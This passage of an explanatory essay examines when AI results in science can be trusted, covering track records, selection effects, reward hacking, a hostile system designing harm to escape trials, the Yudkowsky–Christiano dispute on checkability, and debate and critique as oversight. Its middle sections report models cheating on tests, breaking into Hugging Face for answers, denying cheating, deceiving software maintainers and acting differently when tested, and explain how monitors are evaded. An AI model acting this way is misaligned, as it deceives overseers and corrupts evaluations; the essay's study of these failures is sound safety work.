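A track record is most useful when people find out quickly whether the system was right. In 1970, grandmasters could have tested a chess program by grading its moves. Manheim points out that this would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Under the Elo system, which rates programs by their games against each other, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

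1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. A grandmaster who cannot see the point of a top program's move therefore still has a strong reason to think it is good.

A system can have a weakness that even a very long track record doesn't reveal. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat their program. The same strategy also won some games against other top programs, so those programs' ordinary games against each other had not revealed the flaw.

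Weather forecasts come with probabilities, which people can also test. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 days and a 20% chance on another 50. If it rains on 40 of the first 50 days and 10 of the others, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on only 30 of the first 50, the 80% forecasts were overconfident.

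Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Since it rained on half of the 100 days in the first case, a second forecaster who said 50% every day would also be perfectly calibrated, but would not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score measures this difference by averaging (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the first forecaster scores 0.16 while the second scores 0.25.

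AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In 2024 Google DeepMind compared its model GenCast with the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using 2019 weather that GenCast had not seen in training. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, each for a particular quantity, height and number of days ahead. The European Centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. Forecasters compare such models' forecasts with observations every day, so they would soon notice if a model began to fail.

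But forecasters have much less evidence about rare weather. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from an AI weather model's training data. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms, predicting weaker ones instead. A model trained without strong storms from just one ocean did better, because it could learn from storms elsewhere. A good record on ordinary days would not have revealed the first model's weakness.

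AlphaFold's record comes partly from a contest in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins before the measured shapes are public. In 2020 the typical error in its predictions of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant. AlphaFold also gives each part of a structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. These scores are useful, but when Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data in 2023, they found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts with the highest confidence.

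A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. In a standard test, it placed about three-quarters of them within 2 ångströms of the measured position. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested it and similar programs on structures published after the programs' training data ended, and found that they did much worse when the drug and its binding site were unlike those in the training data. The imagined cancer molecule would probably be such a case, so biologists should give AlphaFold's overall success rate less weight when judging its prediction for that molecule.

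### A hundred correct results

Process reliabilists have a related difficulty, called the generality problem. Someone who sees a maple tree through a window on a sunny afternoon is using eyesight, eyesight in good light, and eyesight applied to maple trees. Each may have a different success rate, and it is unclear which rate should count. Similarly, an AI system's claim that the molecule is harmless after 20 years is a claim about biology, a claim about a drug, and a claim about delayed harm. The system may have an excellent record on the first two and none on the third.

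A system's track record can fail to carry over from one country to another. Durán describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States but matched local doctors' judgement in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark. However, the rate of agreement with doctors does not measure whether the system helped patients.

Suppose an AI system has predicted whether each of 100 molecules would shrink tumours in mice, and was right every time. By the rule of three, its error rate on similar predictions is probably below 3%. To see what this implies about late harm, suppose that people at first considered three possibilities equally likely:

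| Possibility | Chance of being right about tumours | Chance of being right about late harm |
|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 99% | 99% |
| Good only at tumours | 99% | 20% |
| Poor at both | 20% | 20% |

Before seeing any results, they would give the system's next claim about late harm a 46% chance of being right, which is the average of the last column. A hundred correct predictions about tumours practically rule out the third possibility but are equally likely under the other two, so the chance rises only to about 60%, and a million more would not raise it further. A single correct prediction about late harm would raise it to 86%, but people would have to wait 20 years to check it.

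The system could simulate those 20 years and confirm its own prediction, but this would not count as a success. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver who reads "full" on her fuel gauge, concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. An AI system's track record likewise has to be based on outcomes that people have measured independently of the system.

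The equations have the same problem, because even if they passed every laboratory and telescope test, they would have no track record at energies that experiments cannot reach.

Breakthroughs are rare, so a track record of them is short. If an AI system's first three cures all worked, its true success rate could still be as low as 37%, because a system with that rate would succeed three times out of three about 5% of the time.

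AI companies also replace their models often, and a new version may not be good at the same things. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. But all 500 numbers were prime, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime". Neither version could do the task, so the March version's record was misleading.

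Unchanged software can also fail in a new setting. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed was higher, which produced a number too large for the space the software had for storing it.

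A success rate does not show whether errors will occur together. If an AI system misjudges 1% of drugs, its mistakes might be unrelated, or they might all come from one false assumption about how the body handles a new class of molecule. In the second case, its record would look excellent until doctors started using that class, and then most of the drugs in it could fail at once. A good record also cannot rule out that a system behaves well only while people are testing it.

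### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys objects that reliabilists count errors without considering how bad they are. If a face-recognition program has an excellent record and then badly misidentifies one suspect, its success rate hardly changes. Humphreys thinks such an error can still be a reason to stop calling the program reliable.

Durán replies that serious errors happen when some evidence of reliability is wrong, inadequate or missing. With Ariane 5, engineers could have found the fault by formally verifying the software for the new rocket. He argues that people should look for the missing check and suspend or revise their judgement until they have dealt with it. This advice is sensible when people know what to check, but with an unexplained drug they might learn which check was missing only after patients had been harmed.

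Schmidt and Blatt argue that computational reliabilism should also cover a system's users and the ethical stakes. A 1% error rate might be acceptable for suggesting molecules to test in the laboratory, but not for deciding which drugs to give to a hundred million healthy people.

### Suggesting an idea or providing the evidence

How much an AI system's reliability matters depends on how people use its output. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old philosophical distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring shape of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Chemists could test the idea, so they didn't have to decide whether dreams are reliable.

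One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. In 2021 mathematicians working with Google DeepMind wanted to know whether a knot's geometric properties were connected to its signature, a number from a different branch of the subject. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection seemed likely. The mathematicians found which three geometric measurements mattered most, guessed a formula, revised it after finding counterexamples and then proved a theorem. The proof does not depend on the network, so the network's opacity does not weaken it.

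Duede's other example is less convincing. In 2018 researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, it rated the first as more likely 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the existing theory. The researchers then found three measures of stress in the ground that explained most of the network's predictions. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a model with only two adjustable numbers. Geologists may therefore have learned less from the network than it seemed, although they can still test the stress measures separately.

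Duede thinks opacity is a serious problem when a network's output is itself the finding, and that past accuracy is usually not enough to meet scientists' standards. He counts protein structure prediction as such a case. His view seems too strict for weather forecasts, which people reasonably use as evidence because forecasters test them every day on the same kind of claim. Ratti discusses a more permissive proposal by the philosopher Alex John London, who suggested in 2019 that doctors should handle opaque AI as they handle treatments they cannot explain, with careful testing for each use.

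Duede's distinction works well for the molecule's effect on tumours, because a randomised trial provides the evidence wherever the idea came from. But the system's record still affects how likely a drug that passes the trial is to work. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works, and a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look helpful. A drug that passes then has about a 78% chance of being effective if one in ten of the system's suggestions work, and about a 97% chance if half of them do.

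Late harm is different because no trial can settle it before a health service has to decide. If the service gave the molecule to healthy people because the AI system predicted it would be safe for 20 years, it would be treating the prediction as the evidence, even though the system had no track record with predictions of that kind.

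## Results that pass the tests but are wrong or harmful

Suppose the cancer molecule passes every test and later turns out to be useless or harmful. It may have passed by luck, because a system that picks the best of many candidates tends to pick one whose test results overstate how good it is. Training might also have taught the system to produce molecules that score well instead of ones that help patients. The most worrying possibility is that the system was trying to get a harmful drug accepted. Repeating the tests can expose a lucky result, but it is much less useful if the system designed the molecule to pass them.

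### The best of a million candidates

Suppose a laboratory tests a million molecules in mice, and each one truly shrinks tumours by 20%. The measurement errors are random and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They cancel out across all the molecules, but the molecule with the highest score is the one with the largest upward error. The largest of a million such errors averages about 4.9 standard deviations, or 49 percentage points, so that molecule will seem to shrink tumours by about 69%, although it is no better than the rest.

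This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Luck raises the top score by about 2.5 standard deviations among 100 equally good molecules, and by about 3.2 among 1,000.

Real molecules differ in their effects, so the search can still find a good one. If the true effects vary as much as the errors do, the molecule that scores best out of a million will, on average, appear to shrink tumours by about 89% but actually shrink them by about 54%. The laboratory will have found a very good molecule but overestimated its effect. Testing it again would correct the estimate, because the new measurement's error played no part in choosing the molecule.

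A second test helps much less if the laboratory measures the wrong thing. Doctors want patients to live longer, but they often rank drugs by a surrogate endpoint, such as how small a tumour looks on a scan. If a drug makes the tumour look smaller without helping patients live longer, repeating the scan will give the same misleading result. The cancer drug bevacizumab, for example, makes the blood vessels in brain tumours less leaky, so less of the dye used in scans enters the tumour. The tumour can then look smaller without containing fewer cancer cells. In two large trials published in 2014, bevacizumab delayed the apparent worsening of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, but patients did not live longer.

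Searching more candidates does not make a top-scoring one more likely to be a real success. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is a cure, while one in 1,000 makes tumours look smaller without extending life, and both kinds get top scores. A million candidates would then include about 10 cures and 1,000 molecules of the second kind, so a top-scoring molecule would have about a 1% chance of being a cure. With a billion candidates, the chance would still be about 1%. Doctors would have to measure survival to tell the two kinds apart.

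An AI system could also do the search internally and present only one molecule. People would then not know whether it was the best of ten or of ten million, so they could not judge how much to discount its score.

### Training that rewards passing the test

Much of modern AI training works like this kind of selection, repeated many times. Developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If some attempts score well without doing what the developers wanted, the model learns to produce those too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

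A wrong result can pass the tests without any intention to deceive. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to spot pneumonia on chest scans. The model had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and it did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

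More recent models have cheated in ways that look deliberate. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts tests and AI models, apparently to find answers to a test they were taking.

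Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. When METR discarded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

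Telling a model that its work matters does not seem to reduce cheating much. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR experiment on one programming task, in which a model cheated 80% of the time. It still cheated 70% of the time when the instructions said that researchers would use the program to fight Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts. It cheated 95% of the time when the instructions asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. These differences may be partly due to chance, but no wording came close to stopping the cheating.

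The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most would not admit it when asked. AISI checks the records of its published capability tests by hand and says that, as far as it knows, it has not missed any cheating in them. It cannot be certain, because any cheating it missed would not be counted.

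The newest models from some companies cheat much less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 test in which the security company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. OpenAI had already reported that, in a simulation of over 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

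OpenAI says it changed its training data and its grading, so the models may well have improved. But METR warned in June that it could become more worried if later models had a much cleaner record, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was at least fairly obvious. A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore good news only if people have a separate reason to think they would still detect cheating.

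Baum (2026) explains in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* why training can push models in this direction. Suppose a model earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 50 if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. It succeeds 20% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% if it breaks them, and the monitor catches 10% of violations. Following the rules earns an average of 2 points, and breaking them earns 9 − 5 = 4, so training will favour breaking them. If the monitor caught 20% of violations, breaking the rules would lose a point on average, and training would favour following them. But further training can also make the model better at evading the monitor, which lowers the detection rate again. Baum adds that a model may learn to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble safety training.

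Paul Christiano made this worry the centre of a public warning in November 2026. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that he said in a Toronto lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". One reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises a later interview in which he said that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

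Most of these cases involve software, where a model gets its score within minutes or hours. Developers training a system to design drugs could not wait years for a trial after each attempt, so they would probably score its molecules with a program that predicts their effects. The system could then learn to find molecules that the program scores too highly. A trial would expose a molecule that did not work, but not one that worked and caused harm 20 years later. If no grader measures late harm, training would not discourage it, and would favour a harmful molecule if it shrank tumours slightly more than a safe one.

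### A system that wants a harmful result accepted

A stronger assumption is that the system aims to cause the harm. Here, a system "wants" a harmful result accepted if it chooses its outputs to get that result accepted, whatever it is like inside.

People usually plan tests to find accidental faults. A fault that appears with probability q in each test, like a rare side effect in a clinical trial, escapes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. It therefore seems that people can be as safe as they want if they pay for enough tests.

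This works only if q is above zero. A designer who wanted to hide a fault could choose one that the tests would never reveal, such as damage that starts ten years after treatment. In a one-year trial, q would then be zero, and the trial would miss the fault however many patients took part.

Accidental harm can also come late, but a trial is more likely to catch it than to catch deliberate harm. Suppose doctors think there is a 10% chance that the molecule is harmful, and that 99% of accidentally harmful molecules would reveal themselves within a year. If the molecule passes a thorough one-year trial, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 0.1%. But if it came from a hostile system that would propose a harmful molecule only if it could pass the trial, the chance stays at 10%, because a harmful molecule would be as likely to pass as a safe one.

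People have already designed products to pass tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

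Surprise tests like this are useful against a hostile AI system too, because it can't prepare for a test it does not foresee. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's observation that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and change their behaviour. Similarly, a system that designed a molecule could have predicted what an ordinary trial would measure. Regulators could add unexpected measurements to the trial, but they still could not measure effects that appear only 20 years later.

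Certificates and machine-checked proofs are much harder for a hostile system to fake. If it claims to have factored 8,051, anyone can multiply the two factors it gives and see whether the product is 8,051. The system could only get a false result accepted by exploiting a mistake in the checking software or in the statement of the theorem. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that such mistakes exist, but people can look for them and fix them.

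No publicly known case involves an AI system promoting a scientific result in order to cause harm. The flaws that critics found in the quantum gravity paper, for instance, look like ordinary mistakes. The closest evidence comes from experiments and security incidents. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model that learned to game its tests also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, with safety filters switched off, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. In one case, which Field reports Christiano used as an example, an agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a real software project. AISI said that the agents' attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

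These incidents show that some systems will deceive people who stand in the way of a goal, though not that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, since they were pursuing the goals of a test. In a March review of Anthropic's risk assessment, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It also suspected that similar behaviour had gone undetected. Systems whose cheating has been so easy to spot are probably unlikely to carry out a hidden scheme in science, but that is weak reassurance about more capable ones.

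### Yudkowsky's claim and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks people will be unable to check the outputs of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that most need checking. In "AGI Ruin", an essay first posted in June 2022 that MIRI now publishes in revised form, he argues that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and could safely save the world once checked. By "pivotal" he means powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world, so his claim does not cover every useful result.

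He argues that a system smarter than people will consider options they would never think of. People only partly understand the world its output acts on, so they cannot tell by inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good. A plan that people could not have made themselves must rely on something they don't know, so they cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything it will do. A system might also choose its outputs to deceive them.

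In one of his comparisons, someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then.

Christiano replied later that month that the claim was probably wrong and much too confident. He drew on the general view that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and he also disliked the idea of a pivotal act. He thought AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as safety research that people can evaluate, so no single output would have to save the world.

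Others objected that his examples came from people doing honest work, and that a result designed to mislead could be much harder to check. Christiano replied that building a computer chip that only looked useful would probably be harder than building a useful one. He added that other people could recognise a good argument that the chip was useless more easily than someone could create the deception.

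To pass a randomised trial, a fake cancer cure would have to keep patients alive, and a drug that does that is not a fake. But testing whether something works can miss a hidden flaw in a chip that works well, or harm that a real cure causes 20 years later. Because such a drug works, its designer only has to keep the harm outside what people measure.

In the air conditioner comparison, the person from the thirteenth century could switch the machine on, feel the cold air and verify that it works without understanding it. They could not find out this way that it was damaging the atmosphere. Refrigerators and air conditioners began using chlorofluorocarbons around 1930, but scientists did not recognise until 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

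Christiano is closer to right about the molecule when the patient is dying, because a trial can show that it extends life even if its designer was hostile. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when the molecule is for a hundred million healthy people, who mainly need to know whether it causes harm later.

The equations are less dangerous while people only study them. Many formulas can fit the same measurements, so a hostile system could offer equations that were correct wherever experiments can reach and wrong elsewhere. The harm would come when engineers built something that depended on the untested part. They could test each device on a small scale first, but if its first failure was catastrophic, they would have no chance to fix it and try again. Yudkowsky considers this lack of a second chance the main source of danger from AI in general.

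The two men disagree less about the overall danger than it might seem from this exchange. Christiano already put the risk of people losing control to AI at about 20% in 2022, and his 2026 warning was more urgent.

### Which safeguards would help

Independent replication is best at catching results that were due to luck. A second laboratory that makes the molecule from its recipe and tests it on new animals will get a fair estimate of its effect, however many candidates the first laboratory discarded. If the system has learned to exploit the score the first laboratory used, the second needs to measure something different, preferably survival. Replication does not help if the system has timed the harm to appear after the trials end, since even twenty one-year trials would miss harm that begins in the tenth year.

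Doctors and engineers can also ask for a simpler design. A short program has fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed, and people may be able to read all of it. They could also prefer equations with fewer adjustable constants, or a molecule that resembles drugs people have taken for decades. But a simple structure does not guarantee simple effects in the body. A thalidomide molecule has only 29 atoms, yet the drug injured about 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

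A related safeguard limits how much the system can choose. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed picking at random from the best options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose chemists draw up a list of ordinary drug-like molecules, of which one in a million would cause a catastrophe. An AI system ranks the list, and the chemists pick at random from the top 1%. Even if the system put every catastrophic molecule in that top 1%, the chance of picking one would be 1 in 10,000.

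This protection means accepting lower-scoring molecules. If scores follow a bell curve, molecules in the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. The real loss is smaller because some of that difference is luck, but a revolutionary cure may not be on the chemists' list at all. The calculation also depends on the chemists' estimate of one in a million, which they would have to justify without the system's help.

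Staged release means giving the molecule to a few people first and expanding only if they stay well. It limits the damage from all three causes, provided the stages are slow enough. If a drug starts with 1,000 users and the number doubles every d years, then by the time a harm with a delay of T years first appears, the number of people who have taken it is

1,000 × 2^(T/d)

| Time for the number of users to double | Harm after 1 year | Harm after 10 years | Harm after 20 years |
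|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 2 years | 1,400 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 5 years | 1,150 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The table assumes that doctors recognise the harm at once and stop, but they may take years to recognise harm that resembles a common illness. A small early stage may also fail to reveal effects that depend on how many people use a product, such as the spread of resistant bacteria when an antibiotic is widely used.

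Delaying a good drug leads to avoidable deaths. If this one would save one healthy person in 1,000 each year, keeping it from 100 million people for ten years would lead to about a million deaths. A health service could prevent some of them by setting a different pace for each group. Patients with advanced cancer could have the drug as soon as a trial showed that it extended their lives, while people at low risk waited for evidence from those who had taken it longest. Few patients with advanced cancer live for 20 years, so some healthy volunteers would also have to start early to provide long-term evidence.

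Long follow-up makes the slow stages informative, but someone has to decide whom to follow. From about 1940, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues studied eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer and found that seven of their mothers had taken the drug while pregnant with them. Following only the mothers would have missed this. Doctors noticed the link because the cancer was almost unknown at that age and most other women their age had never been exposed to the drug. If nearly everyone had been exposed, the cancer would have been harder to trace to the drug. A health service releasing the molecule should therefore also keep records on a large group of people who have not taken it.

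## Using other AI systems as checkers

Before giving the cancer molecule to anyone, doctors could use a second AI system to look for mistakes in the first one's work. If the systems disagreed, the doctors would have to decide which to believe, although they could not have designed the molecule themselves. Similarly, a judge who could not design a bridge can still rule on why one collapsed, after engineers for each side have questioned each other's calculations.

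Scalable oversight methods are ways for weaker judges, human or machine, to evaluate work they could not have produced. Most of these methods rely on Christiano's view that checking a result is easier than finding it, and use AI systems to keep checking manageable as results become more complicated.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge decides which is right. Suppose one system, the claimant, argues that the 1,024 numbers in a table add up to 500,000, and the other, the challenger, argues that they do not. The judge has time to look up only one number. The claimant must give totals for the top and bottom halves of the table that add up to 500,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too, so the challenger picks that half and the claimant splits it again.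 After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up to check the claimant's figure.

Here a lie is easier to refute than to defend. A claimant who gives a false total must be wrong about some number, and the challenger only has to pick a wrong smaller total at each step until they reach it. An honest claimant survives every challenge because all the smaller totals are correct.

Debate fails if the challenger cannot find the error. A challenger might notice that an argument for the molecule's safety would also prove that arsenic is safe, and still be unable to say which of the argument's thousand steps is wrong. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They have designed more complicated debate rules to deal with it, but this work is mostly theoretical.

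In Irving's first experiment, a program tried to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. People answered correctly 60% of the time on their own and 88% of the time after reading a debate between AI systems that could quote the story. However, the advantage shrinks when judges can see the story themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests this is because some of the benefit came from finding evidence, not from checking it better. Doctors might have all the data on the molecule and still not understand it, so experiments in which judges can see all the evidence are more relevant to them.

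Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments of this kind with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single copy of Claude argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy did not improve.

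This is a real gain, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People did not do clearly better on related questions about the same topic either. Weighted voting by groups of people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The single adviser's failure matters because people usually consult one AI system at a time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. The advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate.

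Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Weak AI judges may do better if their advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but worsened that of stronger judges by about 3%. A consensus would not help a judge much if both advisers had made the same mistake.

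Oversight becomes harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, a very large lead in chess. They estimated a success rate of about 52% in a debate game and less than 14% in three other games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code.

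### Critique

One AI system can also search another's work for errors, leaving a person or a weaker system to decide which are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The program checks only whether a file's address begins with those characters. An AI critic points out that the program would therefore also open files in a folder such as "/safedir2". Many programmers would overlook this error, but most could confirm it once someone had pointed it out.

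Critique therefore requires a critic that can find the flaw and a judge who can recognise it. If a critic warned that the molecule would cause harm after 20 years, doctors might have no way to confirm the warning.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write criticisms of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug, so they knew what a good critic should find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the AI's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it raised fewer false alarms than it did alone and caught about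 as many bugs.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

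The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. There it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests it would be useful to test whether a critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong before relying on it. A single criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

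Developers could also use critics during training, when a model may learn to fool whatever is grading it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model graded the solutions without seeing the correct answers. With no critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its grades kept rising. When a copy of the solver argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

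But the critic learned to fool the judge as well. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which left the critic less room to explain a subtle point. They suspect that players trained through debate will usually learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The word limit is a serious problem for the molecule, since explaining what is wrong with it might take far more than 150 words.

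### Prover-verifier training

Developers can also train a system to write solutions that are easier to check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, and *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to school maths problems.

For example, the problem might be to find how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 7 boxes of 12 and sells 5 pens. A large model, the prover, plays two roles. In its "helpful" role, it is rewarded for a solution that is correct and convincing, such as 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 5 = 79. In its "sneaky" role, it is rewarded for one that is convincing but wrong, such as 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 + 5 = 89. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The developers then train the prover against the improved verifier and repeat this for several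 rounds. The verifier becomes harder to fool, and the helpful solutions become more accurate and easier to check.

The method assumes that solutions a small model can check will also be easy for people to check. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. In later rounds of prover-verifier training, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. The sneaky solutions became harder to catch, though the team warns that this part of the study may have been flawed.

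This clarity reduced accuracy, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% when the team trained it only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a larger drop in a smaller model, from 57.0% to 22.3%. They avoided most of it by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. Together they scored 56.9%, almost the same as the original 57.0%. However, Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

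It is harder to see how this would work for the molecule or the equations, because both teams needed problems with known answers to train their models. A system could practise on solved physics problems, but nobody knows whether its explanations would stay honest and clear on unsolved ones. The verifier also cannot be too weak. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training became unstable when the verifier had used about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, although better settings might have helped. People checking a highly capable AI system could be at a similar disadvantage.

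### Judging research proposals

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. Researchers also have to judge which projects are worth pursuing, and those judgments can't be checked against known answers.

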